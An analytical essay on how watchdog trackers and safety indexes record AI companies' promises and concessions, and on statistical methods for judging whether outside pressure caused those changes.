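Several groups keep lists of AI companies' promises, policies and failings. These lists make it much easier to find out what a company did, but none of them includes a rating of how likely it is that outside pressure was the cause. If OpenAI ever lets outside assessors read its Slack messages, for example, readers will need to know who had asked for this, when they asked and what else was happening at the time to judge why it did so.

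### Promises kept and missed

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are well suited to a list because sixteen named companies made the same promise with the same deadline, 10 February 2025. The Midas Project, an American nonprofit that campaigns for AI companies to adopt safer practices, built its Seoul Commitment Tracker to check whether they kept it. The tracker divides the promise into five components and gives each company a letter grade. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen had not publicly met every component. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. At least four months after the deadline, The Midas Project still stated on its home page that the deadline "has now arrived", which suggests that updating the tracker was not a priority.

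METR keeps a simpler list without grades, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which links to each published safety framework and names the signatories that have not published one. A companion document, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), compares what the frameworks contain. METR first published the comparison in August 2024 and updated it in December 2025. By then, twelve companies had frameworks, and four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories.

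The two lists can differ on the same company. In March 2025 METR's list included xAI's framework, while the Midas Project had just named xAI among the companies that fell short. Both were right, because xAI had published a framework, but only as a draft.

Both lists start from a fixed set of signatories, so they include companies that failed as well as those that succeeded. The February 2025 figures imply that six of the sixteen companies (38%) had met every component. This measures how many companies kept a promise, but some of them might have written a framework even if they hadn't promised to.

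### Grades for safety

Zach Stein-Perlman, who worries that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, ran AI Lab Watch alone. When it launched, it had no funding and no ties to any organisation. He listed actions companies could take to make AI safer and used public information to score the leading companies on them. In May 2025 he rebuilt the scorecard and, according to AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*, started a second site to analyse companies' tests for dangerous capabilities.

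In AI Lab Watch's *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has published a similar scorecard since 2024 and now updates it twice a year. The July edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies and six areas of safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that seven reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, and that five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey.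 Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute has become more open about wanting the grades to change companies' behaviour. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that reproduces an IEEE Spectrum article on the first edition, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying, "The purpose of this is not to shame anybody." In 2026 the institute wrote that it makes companies' practices comparable to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". This aim is reasonable, but it makes the Index one of the pressures whose effects an analyst would want to measure.

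Each edition describes the companies at one moment. The institute finished scoring the July 2025 edition early that month, too soon to include xAI's release of Grok 4. A company could publish a policy in August and withdraw it in October without either event appearing in the July or December grades.

A company's rise in the rankings also shows little about why it rose. Meta moved from sixth to fourth between December 2025 and July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted in December that Meta had a new safety framework, which might explain some of the improvement. But only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth in December, so a small change could have moved Meta up two places. Even if the framework was the reason, the ranking would not show whether Meta wrote it in response to critics, new laws or competitors.

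### Logs of broken promises

The Midas Project also runs Watchtower, an online log of changes to companies' safety policies and of apparent violations. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the project's newsletter, describes several entries from 2025 and early 2026. One concerns the 12 February 2026 upgrade to Google's Deep Think, a mode that gives a model more time to reason. The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that the tests of the older Gemini 3 Pro still applied and later added that Google had run extra ones. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along.

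The suspicion may be wrong, but the entry is useful because it preserves what Google said before the new model came out. Such statements are hard to reconstruct a year later, and having them on record makes it harder for a company to change its account of its plans.

The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, two American watchdog groups, published *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a collection of criticisms of OpenAI, on 18 June 2025. It covers OpenAI's restructuring, Sam Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. The Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), says that the report documents hundreds of sources. The publishers say they took no money or help from OpenAI's competitors or from Elon Musk, who was suing the company at the time.

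The OpenAI Files are a case against the company, so they give little space to its concessions. The front page quotes Vox's account of the exit agreements but omits OpenAI's decision to withdraw them less than a week later. It mentions OpenAI's promise to keep the nonprofit in control, but warns that the details might leave the nonprofit too weak. The June 2025 version came out four months before the settlement with the attorneys general, so it does not cover how the dispute ended.

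Issue One's *Big Tech's Broken Promises* is a similar log for large technology companies. It lists public promises that companies made to protect users or the information users rely on, and later withdrew, significantly altered or never carried out. By design it leaves out the promises companies kept, so nobody can use it to calculate how often they break their promises.

### Wins that campaigners claim

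PauseAI's list of milestones includes almost no concessions from AI companies. It mainly covers PauseAI's protests, such as one outside OpenAI's headquarters in February 2024 and coordinated protests in thirteen countries that May, and its growth into a network of national groups. PauseAI claims little credit in the list, but a donor can't use it to judge what the protests achieved.

PauseAI came closer to claiming results when it announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute. It wrote that its volunteers "and others" had contacted senators to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a federal bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, a margin so large that PauseAI's calls were very unlikely (about 2%) to have been necessary.

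According to a summary posted under *One year of PauseAI UK*, the author thinks the parliamentarians' letter of August 2025 was at least partly why Google gave the UK AI Security Institute access to Gemini 3 Pro before its release. This is plausible because Google had just admitted that the Institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release, which Google's critics had complained about most. But the Institute already worked with Google and had its own reasons to want early access. The letter was probably unnecessary, with about a 25% chance that Google would have withheld early access without it.

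### Does any list record causes?

Some of the lists mention causes in passing. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 Index notes that OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy "only after media reports" about its non-disparagement clauses. This establishes only the order of events, though readers will naturally infer that the reports caused the publication. The two were about five months apart, and a complaint to the SEC came in between. The OpenAI Files more directly blame investors for OpenAI's plan to remove its profit caps, citing OpenAI's own admission. Neither list records causes in a separate field or gives a degree of confidence in them.

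One list of past attempts to restrain technologies, the online forum post *Efficacy of AI Activism*, does estimate how much protest changed the probability of each outcome. For the removal of nuclear weapons from Kazakhstan in the early 1990s, it estimates a change of 5–15%. One reader mistook these figures for the probabilities with and without protests, when they were the low and high estimates of the difference between the two. Anyone who publishes such figures should define them where they first appear.

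### The missing failures

Campaigners announce a campaign when it starts and again if it wins, but they have little reason to announce that they lost. A list compiled from announcements will therefore overrepresent successes. Suppose a campaign group's website lists ten wins but doesn't show how many campaigns the group ran. Its success rate would be 83% if it ran 12 campaigns and 10% if it ran 100.

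Lists of wins from successful movements have this problem too. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project and used to work in animal advocacy, cited Chicken Watch, a tracker of animal welfare pledges, as showing 586 commitments from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors. Those totals alone don't show how many companies refused.

#### Cognition

The Midas Project's first major campaign shows how easily a failure can drop out of the record. Johnston (2024) launched it on 13 June 2024 in *Announcing The Midas Project*. It targeted Cognition, a start-up that sells Devin, an AI agent that writes and runs code with little supervision. The campaign demanded that Cognition publish an industry-standard safety policy based on evaluations of its product's risks. Cognition had not replied to the project's emails, so the project asked supporters to sign a petition and share the campaign on social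 media.

A commenter objected that Cognition seemed to build on other companies' models, and that campaigners should press the companies that train the most powerful ones. Johnston agreed that those companies mattered more, but thought they would take far more resources to beat. Cognition was far behind on safety and, he wrote, "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this". He added that the group planned to keep up the pressure until it won.

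METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with safety frameworks does not include Cognition. The company does have an *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), dated 4 September 2024, twelve weeks after the campaign began. This could be counted as a partial win only on a generous reading, because the policy sets rules for customers, whereas the campaign wanted the company to test its own product. Software companies routinely publish such policies, so the campaign is unlikely (about 5%) to have been necessary for this one.

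The home page that the Midas Project put up after the OpenAI Files came out lists its newsletter, an open letter to OpenAI, the Files and the Seoul tracker as its initiatives, but doesn't mention the Cognition campaign. The omission may not be significant, since small groups often drop old projects from their websites.

The failure is still worth recording because it is some evidence against Johnston's theory that small companies are easier to move. Suppose that such a campaign has a 60% chance of success if the theory is right and 25% if it is wrong (both figures are invented). Failure is then about half as likely if the theory is right, so someone who gave the theory a 50% chance should lower that to about 35%. Campaigners who never hear about the failure can't make this adjustment.

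#### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company announced a pause. The letter also asked companies and independent experts to use the pause to develop shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

A single "not met" entry for the letter would be accurate about the pause but would leave out what happened to the protocols. METR dates the first published safety frameworks to September 2023, six months after the letter. The demand for protocols was at best half met, because each company wrote its own framework and did not submit it to the outside audits that the letter had described. The letter was probably not necessary for the frameworks (there is about a 20% chance that it was), because companies had promised the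 White House in July that they would test their models and report on safety.

An entry without dates could also make the letter look more successful than it was. A careless list-maker could credit the letter with the training pauses of 2026, although they came more than three years later and followed the companies' own security incidents.

### Quiet changes and interested keepers

Some effects of pressure never become public. A company may drop a plan before announcing it because executives expect a backlash, or grant a request on the condition that nobody publicizes it. Lists that cover only public changes leave out these wins. They also miss quiet reversals, such as an edit to a web page that nobody had saved. Regularly copying companies' policy pages would catch the edits, but not the reasons for them. Cognition's policy has a public revision log, which is better than many companies manage,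 but the entries list only what changed and when.

The people who keep the lists are often involved in the pressure campaigns themselves. The Midas Project grades companies and says it will mobilise employees, customers and allies until a company adopts the safeguards the group wants. Johnston disclosed in 2024 that he was a board member of PauseAI, which the Future of Life Institute later funded. The institute also organised the 2023 pause letter.

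Campaigners may exaggerate wins to please donors and reversals to convince legislators that voluntary promises fail. A group that keeps both kinds of list could overstate both.

The lists are still useful. Most entries rest on public documents that anyone can check, and the Future of Life Institute leaves the grading to independent reviewers. People without a strong interest in the subject also seldom do this work for long. AI Lab Watch, which had no funder and no campaign, ended when the one man running it stopped. The better remedy is for the lists' keepers to separate what they observed from what they infer, so that a sceptic can accept the dates without accepting the conclusion.

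### A format for recording pressure

A useful record needs seven pieces of information:

- **Demand:** what critics asked for, in their own words from before the outcome, with separate entries for separate requests.
- **Date of pressure:** when they first asked publicly, and any later escalation.
- **Date of change:** when the company decided, if known, and otherwise when it announced the change. "None" is a valid entry.
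- **Stated reason:** the company's own explanation.
- **Rival explanations:** whichever of the seven common rivals could apply, and any others.
- **Grade for cause:** the probability that the result would have been different without the pressure, with separate figures for whether the change happened within a year, when it happened and what it contained.
- **Status:** whether the concession survives, and when someone last checked.

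xAI's safety framework shows why the dates need care. The company published a draft in February 2025, when the Seoul promise fell due, and set itself a new deadline of 10 May. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported the Midas Project's finding that it had missed this one too. xAI published a fuller version in August. Gallagher describes that as six months past a "self-imposed deadline", but it was six months past the Seoul deadline and three months past xAI's own.

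The Midas Project's complaint probably did not cause xAI to publish its framework. xAI had already promised one and written a draft, and a new European code of practice placed similar obligations on companies that signed it. The three-month gap is also too long to suggest a hurried response. There is perhaps a 10% chance that xAI would not have published within a year without outside criticism, and a 25% chance that criticism brought the date forward.

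The table applies the format to eight demands.

| Company and demand | Pressure | Change | Stated reason | Main rival explanations | Grade for cause | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI companies: pause training beyond GPT-4 for six months | March 2023 | None | None | None needed | No change to grade | Unmet |
| OpenAI: stop silencing former staff | May 2024 | May 2024 | Already fixing the equity clause | Prior plan; staff anger | Whether: 90% for releasing former staff, 50% for ending the equity threat | Old terms probably still gone (October 2026) |
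| Cognition: publish a safety policy based on risk evaluations | June 2024 | None | None | None needed | No change to grade | Not on METR's list (December 2025) |
| OpenAI: keep the nonprofit in control | From October 2024 | May and October 2025 | Talks with civic leaders and two attorneys general | Musk's takeover bid | Whether: 75% for the attorneys general, 25% for campaigners | In force, with weaknesses (autumn 2026) |
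| xAI: finish its safety framework | February to May 2025 | August 2025 | None known | Its own promise; European code | Whether: 10%. When: 25% | xAI exempted a model from a key limit within a week |
| Google: publish safety information on Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 2025 | April 2025 | Planned all along | Prior plan; OpenAI's release that day | Whether: 5%. When: 50% | Later leading models had cards on release day |
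| OpenAI: bring back GPT-4o | August 2025 | August 2025 | Users' complaints | Fear of losing subscribers, which the protest itself created | Whether: 90% | Users were protesting its retirement (February 2026) |
| OpenAI: guard against domestic surveillance in its Pentagon contract | By March 2026 | March 2026 | The first deal was rushed | Ordinary repair of a rushed contract | What: 75% | Agreed but unsigned when reported (March 2026) |

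The status column matters most for xAI. The company's August framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. If the Midas Project had counted the framework as a win in August, it would have needed to amend the entry before September.

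Six of the eight rows contain a change, but the table can't be used to estimate a success rate. It favours famous disputes, which reporters and officials documented well, and it includes two failures because somebody went looking for them. Adding up the grades would also be misleading, because the concessions differ so much in value.

Two people should grade each row separately, at least one of whom had no part in the campaign, and publish both grades if they disagree. The list's keeper should also open each record on the day a campaign starts, much as medical researchers register a trial before they know its result. Records could be opened now for two demands from 2026, the July marchers' call for a conditional pause and Von Arx's call for assessors to see OpenAI's Slack messages. If neither has produced a change by the end of 2027, the keeper should record that.

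## What can comparisons across companies show?

A list of wins covers only companies that somebody pressed, so it can't show how often companies make the same change without pressure. An analyst needs to know that to judge what the pressure added. Researchers can get closer to an answer by following several companies, some criticised and some left alone, and comparing how much they changed.

### Difference-in-differences

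Suppose researchers score AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. Campaigners then spend a year criticising one company, and its score rises from 40 to 65. Over the same year, the average score of the companies nobody criticised rises from 45 to 58. (All these figures are invented.)

The criticised company gained 25 points, but some of that gain probably reflects a general move towards openness. It finished 7 points ahead of the others, but that understates its progress because it started 5 points behind. Difference-in-differences avoids both problems by subtracting one group's change from the other's:

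(65 − 40) − (58 − 45) = 25 − 13 = 12

The estimated effect of the criticism is 12 points. This is correct only if the criticised company would otherwise have risen by the same 13 points as the others, an assumption known as parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but earlier scores help in judging the assumption. If the criticised company and the others all gained 6 points the year before, it looks reasonable. If the criticised company gained 15 and the others 2, it was already improving for some other reason, and the criticism may have caused little of its later gain.

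The assumption often fails because of how campaigners choose targets. They tend to criticise a company that has just done something bad, and some bad scores improve without pressure. Google would have scored nothing for Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card in the first week of April 2025 and several points in May, even if no critic had complained. Campaigners may also pick a company because they expect it to give in, and such a company may have been more likely than its rivals to change anyway.

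### Seven companies are very few

Even if trends are equal on average, individual scores move for many reasons. Suppose campaigners criticise one of seven companies and the criticism has no effect. The criticised company still has a 1/7 (14%) chance of showing the largest rise. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable if criticism does nothing. With one criticised company among seven, the p-value can never be smaller than 1/7, however much the company improves, and researchers usually want it below 5%.

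If three of seven companies were criticised, the smallest possible p-value is 1/35 (2.9%), because there are 35 ways to choose three companies from seven. The p-value is that low only if the three criticised companies have the three largest rises. If only one uncriticised company has a larger rise than the lowest of those three, the p-value doubles to 5.7%. The calculation also assumes that campaigners were equally likely to pick any three companies, which is rarely true.

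Adding smaller companies would improve the statistics but make the comparison worse, since a start-up that builds on other people's models has little in common with Google. It is probably better to treat a comparison of seven companies as one piece of evidence in the updating rule used for single cases. The probability that the criticised company has the largest rise is 1/7 if criticism did nothing and perhaps 1/2 if it worked. Observing that result therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 3.5, which would raise a 30% probability that criticism worked to 60%.

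### When researchers named face-analysis companies

The best-known comparison of this kind concerns software from 2017 and 2018 that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) on photographs of parliamentarians chosen to balance gender and skin tone. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018, in a study called *Gender Shades*.

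*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the three named companies and two that the first study had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. In the table, the gap is the difference, in percentage points, between a product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in the first study? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
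|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5 |

Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos on this test in 2017, so their change since then cannot be calculated and the study is not a difference-in-differences. Raji and Buolamwini accepted that they could draw no conclusion about how fast the two companies had improved.

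The missing starting error rates can still be bounded, though. Every named company cut its error rate for darker-skinned women by at least 17.7 percentage points. To have improved by as much, Amazon would have had to start at about 49% and Kairos at about 40%. Random guessing gives an error rate of 50%, and it is hard to believe that Amazon was selling software that did little better than that for these women. The named companies therefore very probably improved faster than Amazon, and probably faster than Kairos.

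This comparison does not establish that being named caused companies to improve. With three named and two unnamed companies, the p-value can be no lower than 1/10. Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon because police were using its software, so it was hardly typical. Kairos had seen the first study, and its chief executive responded to it publicly, so the study may have prompted improvements there too. Buolamwini also had a stake in the answer because she had led the original audit.

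The most persuasive evidence is that IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and that both IBM and Microsoft mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. The audit very likely (about 90%) made those two companies fix the problem sooner. Without it, they would probably (about 60%) have left most of the gap in place for another year, but this is less certain because better training data was already improving this kind of software.

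This result may not apply to AI safety campaigns. Outsiders could buy access to the software, run the test and repeat it a year later, but they can't test whether a board would really halt a release. Even with a repeatable test, the company's own figures needed checking. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but the repeat audit found 17%, largely because IBM had counted only the cases in which its software was most confident.

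### How often do boycotts win?

Research on boycotts covers far more companies. Brayden King's 2008 study of American boycotts found that companies conceded more often when a boycott drew heavy press coverage and when their reputations had already been declining. Companies conceded in one of every four nationally reported boycotts he studied, which is the closest thing to a base rate for campaigns against AI companies.

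The study has no comparison group of companies that weren't boycotted, so even its findings about timing are weak evidence of causation. Reporters may give more coverage to a boycott that already looks likely to succeed, and a company whose reputation is falling has reasons to change course even without a boycott.

Share prices offer a better test of whether protests hurt companies, because analysts can compare a company's shares with the wider market on the days around a protest. King and Sarah Soule made this comparison for protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990. Investors reacted more strongly when the protest concerned workers or customers and when it got more coverage. They reacted less when the company had already been getting a lot of press. That last finding is discouraging for critics of OpenAI, because the company is in the news almost every day and investors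 may learn little from one more bad story.

The one-in-four figure can serve as a rough starting estimate of the chance that an AI company will make some concession to a campaign that reaches the national press. A range of 10% to 40% seems reasonable. Boycotts threaten sales, but AI companies also worry about losing researchers and provoking regulators, which could make them more likely to concede. On the other hand, critics often ask them to give up something central to the business, such as training the next model.

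A forecaster should give the boycott figure less weight as results from AI campaigns accumulate. She could start by treating the 25% as if it came from ten past campaigns with 2.5 wins. If five of the next ten recorded AI campaigns won something, her estimate would rise to 7.5 out of 20, or 37.5%. If she trusted the boycott research more and treated it as worth 40 campaigns, the estimate would be 30%. Either estimate is only the chance that a concession will follow a campaign, not the chance that the campaign will cause it.

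### Three editions of a transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index looks well suited to before-and-after comparisons because it has scored companies repeatedly. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what each company discloses, such as where its training data came from, who tested the model for risks and how many people use it. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, said he hoped the comparison would motivate companies to become more transparent.

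The table shows the five largest companies that appear in all three editions. The 2023 scores, except Meta's, come from Fortune (2023). Most of the other scores come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
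| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Average of every company scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The rise in 2024 was due in large part to a change of method. In 2023 the researchers looked for information companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which the researchers then made public. Fourteen companies did so, and they released new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. Because the companies wrote these reports for the index, the index almost certainly (about 95%) caused the information to appear when it did. Most of it probably (about 80%) would not have come out within a year otherwise. Some of the disclosures were easy to make, though. Several companies earned points by explaining that they hadn't used human labour to create training data.

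#### Did transparency fall in 2025?

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reported that transparency scores fell sharply in 2025, while acknowledging that the criteria had changed. Only nine questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. They also made some questions harder. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for.

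The set of companies also changed. Four of the 13 in the 2025 edition (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) had never been in the index, and they averaged about 22. The other nine averaged 49, so leaving out the newcomers reduces the fall in the average score from 17 points to 9.

Companies also cooperated less in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. One that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six whose reports the researchers had to compile averaged 25. Some of that gap reflects which companies chose to take part, but companies' effort also affects their scores. After companies had a chance to respond to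 their draft scores, the average rose by almost 10 points.

There is still some evidence of a real decline. The Israeli company AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta submitted a report both times and lost 29 points, while IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gained points on the same harder questions. Meta probably (about 75%) became less open. The index can't show whether the industry average fell or stayed flat. A fairer comparison would use only the nine unchanged questions and the nine companies in both editions, though nine questions cover very little.

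#### Did being scored make companies more open?

The gap between the nine returning companies (49) and the four newcomers (22) resembles the one between the named and unnamed face-analysis companies, but it is very weak evidence that being scored makes companies more open. Nobody scored the newcomers in 2023 or 2024, and those missing scores can't be bounded as the error rates could, because the newcomers might easily have been just as secretive all along. They also differ from the returning companies in obvious ways, since two are Chinese and none submitted a report.

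Comparing topics gives a better clue. The researchers have criticised secrecy about training data in every edition of the index, and it remains one of the least transparent areas. Companies facing copyright lawsuits have a strong reason not to disclose whose work they used. But Wan and colleagues report that the index led some companies to disclose how they protect model weights, which they can describe in general terms with little risk. The pattern suggests that a public score leads companies to disclose information only when doing so carries little risk for them.

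Even on model weights, the two studies' figures are not directly comparable. According to the White House study, 5 of 16 companies (31%) had published something about protecting their weights by the end of 2024. A year later, 8 of the index's 13 companies (62%) had published enough to earn a point. Only six companies appear in both groups, four of those six had already published something by the end of 2024, and the studies used different tests. The index did not double the share of companies that disclose, but it probably (about 80%) prompted a few new disclosures, because its researchers were in contact with the companies and could see new answers arrive.

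Wan and colleagues also suggest that large companies try to avoid a very low ranking but see little reason to aim for a high one. They note that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished near the middle. That could be because embarrassment works only on companies near the bottom, but the five companies' similar businesses and legal worries would explain it just as well.

### What did the White House promises change?

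The study of the White House commitments covers more companies than the index did, but only at one moment. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 53% in one version of their paper and 54% in the abstract of the other, a difference that doesn't matter. In the published version, they also give two averages for protecting model weights, 17% and 22.9%, and the higher one can't be right. The topic had three questions, and only five of the 16 companies scored above zero, none with full marks. Those five could have earned at most two-thirds each, which would make the average 20.8%. The 17% figure fits the scores for individual companies.

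The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced models, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else. These gaps are more likely to exist because the White House began with the leading companies, which already had safety teams and published more about their models, than because early promises or peer pressure improved behaviour. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the July signatories' business practices fit the promises better.

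A high score doesn't always reflect good conduct. The average for labelling AI-generated images and audio was 92%, partly because companies that don't make images or audio got the points automatically. The scoring also involved a lot of judgement. Two researchers scored each company separately and disagreed on about a quarter of the scores before settling them by discussion. In the 2025 transparency index, the initial disagreement rate was about 11%.

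Researchers could still make the missing comparisons. Using archived web pages, they could answer the same 30 questions about each company as of June 2023, before anyone signed, and do the same for companies that never signed, such as Mistral and Midjourney. If signatories improved much more than the others, the promises would look more valuable than they do now. This would be much better evidence than a single set of scores, but it would not be conclusive, because the White House chose whom to invite and the companies chose whether to accept.

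### Companies that nobody targeted

Difference-in-differences also assumes that the campaign didn't affect the comparison group. That is doubtful in an industry where a few companies watch one another closely. A rival may copy a concession to avoid becoming the next target. Or it may conclude that openness attracts criticism, and disclose less. The earlier invented scores for one criticised company and six others are compatible with either reaction.

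| How the other six reacted | Rise expected with no campaign | Effect on the criticised company | Effect on each of the other six | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took no notice | 13 | +12 | 0 | +12 |
| Copied the concession | 8 | +17 | +5 | +47 |
| Became more secretive | 18 | +7 | −5 | −23 |

In every row, the criticised company rises from 40 to 65 and the others rise from 45 to 58, so the estimate is always 12 (25 minus 13). The campaign could still have been nearly four times as valuable as it looks from this estimate, or it could have made the industry less open overall.

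The companies that are most alike would make the best comparison, but they are also the most likely to match each other's concessions. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 questions in the 2025 index. When Dario Amodei promised to host outside evaluators, Sam Altman made the same promise that day. An analyst who compared Anthropic with OpenAI would find that pressure on Anthropic had no effect, because both companies made the pledge. A company less likely to react would be a better comparison for both, even though it would be less similar to them.

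#### Does criticism punish openness?

In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, a forum post, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project worried that such campaigns could make AI companies more secretive. A campaign against one company's safety framework had been running advertisements that quoted AI leaders' statements about catastrophic risk. Johnston thought it was good that the leaders spoke openly and that the company had a framework, even an inadequate one. If critics used both against the companies, executives might say less about the dangers, and companies might decide that publishing an imperfect policy brought more trouble than publishing none. Critics would also end up scrutinizing the candid companies rather than the silent ones.

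He contrasted this with animal welfare groups, which publicly praise a restaurant chain for a modest reform even though they want far more. Competitors learn from the praise that they will be rewarded for moving first.

One commenter defended the advertisements, arguing that people would reasonably ask why an executive was building a product he thought might cause a catastrophe, but only if someone told them he thought so. The commenter also pointed out that the campaigners believed the companies were already behaving badly by building ever more powerful models, so they saw little good behaviour to reward. Johnston answered that the public should know about the risk, but he objected to using the statements to damage a company for publishing a safety policy.

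Another commenter thought the chance of AI leaders going quiet was close to zero, because they would not want to give up their control of the public debate. He favoured both more praise and more criticism, from different organisations, and cited evidence from other movements that radical groups make moderate demands easier to win. Johnston replied that this evidence concerns radical action on an issue in general, not attacks on a particular partial reform. In his experience, activists who called cage-free eggs a scam had only made cage-free reforms harder to win. The commenter was persuaded and withdrew his comment.

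Events since then suggest the commenter was right about speech. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote publicly about the dangers in September 2026, after critics had spent years quoting such statements against the industry. Campaigns are unlikely (about 15%) to have made AI leaders noticeably quieter about catastrophic risk. Competition for researchers who care about safety may help explain this, since silence would also hurt the companies by making those researchers harder to recruit.

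Johnston's argument about documents is harder to dismiss, because if a company decided not to write a report, nobody would announce it. Google was criticized over Gemini 2.5 Pro although it had disclosed more than several rivals. Its later safety reports got longer, which is evidence against a chilling effect on Google but not on Meta or xAI. There is perhaps a 25% chance that criticism of relatively open companies has led at least one rival to publish noticeably less than it would have.

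The worry could become more serious because the nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November 2026 cited the companies' own warnings about the technology. A bad news story might not change what executives write, but if a judge relies on those warnings to stop a company from developing new models, lawyers at other AI companies will want to review executives' essays before they are published.

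## How long do concessions last?

The value of a concession depends on how long the company honours it. A researcher who compares companies a year after a campaign may credit the campaign with a change that a company withdraws the following year. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and removed the promise in 2025. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety problem and, according to people who knew the work, never came close to delivering it. Most concessions from AI companies are too recent for anyone to know how long they will last.

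### Kept, diluted, reversed or overtaken by law

A company has kept a concession if it still does what it agreed to do. OpenAI appears to have kept its release of former staff from their exit agreements for more than two years. A concession is diluted if it formally remains but has become weaker, as when xAI exempted a coding model from the honesty limit in its safety framework. It is reversed if the company openly withdraws it, as Google did. It is overtaken by law if a government makes it compulsory, after which nobody can tell whether the company would have continued by choice.

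Outsiders can usually tell when a company reversed a concession, but they often have only the company's word that it kept one. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked companies how they had met the White House commitments of 2023. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, wrote that the company continued to invest in safety "in line with those commitments" and listed its testing and industry partnerships. Google's reply addressed each commitment. On protecting model weights, it described a general security framework and an industry coalition, but Google could have described both even if its weights were no safer than before. When the evidence is a reply like these, it is more accurate to record "no known breach" than "kept".

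### Measuring survival when most concessions are recent

Suppose an analyst tracks five concessions. Companies reverse two of them, after 9 and 20 months. The other three are still in place when she last checks, 12, 24 and 30 months after they were made. A simple count gives a survival rate of three in five, or 60%.

That count treats the concession she last checked at 12 months as if it had outlasted month 20, which she doesn't know. Leaving that concession out would ignore the fact that it lasted at least a year. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they often use the Kaplan–Meier method. At each reversal, the analyst divides the number of concessions that survived it by the number she was still following just before, then multiplies these fractions together.

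| Month | Event | Followed just before | Fraction surviving | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Reversal | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 12 | Last check, still standing | 4 | No change | 80% |
| 20 | Reversal | 3 | 2/3 | 53% |
| 24 | Last check, still standing | 2 | No change | 53% |
| 30 | Last check, still standing | 1 | No change | 53% |

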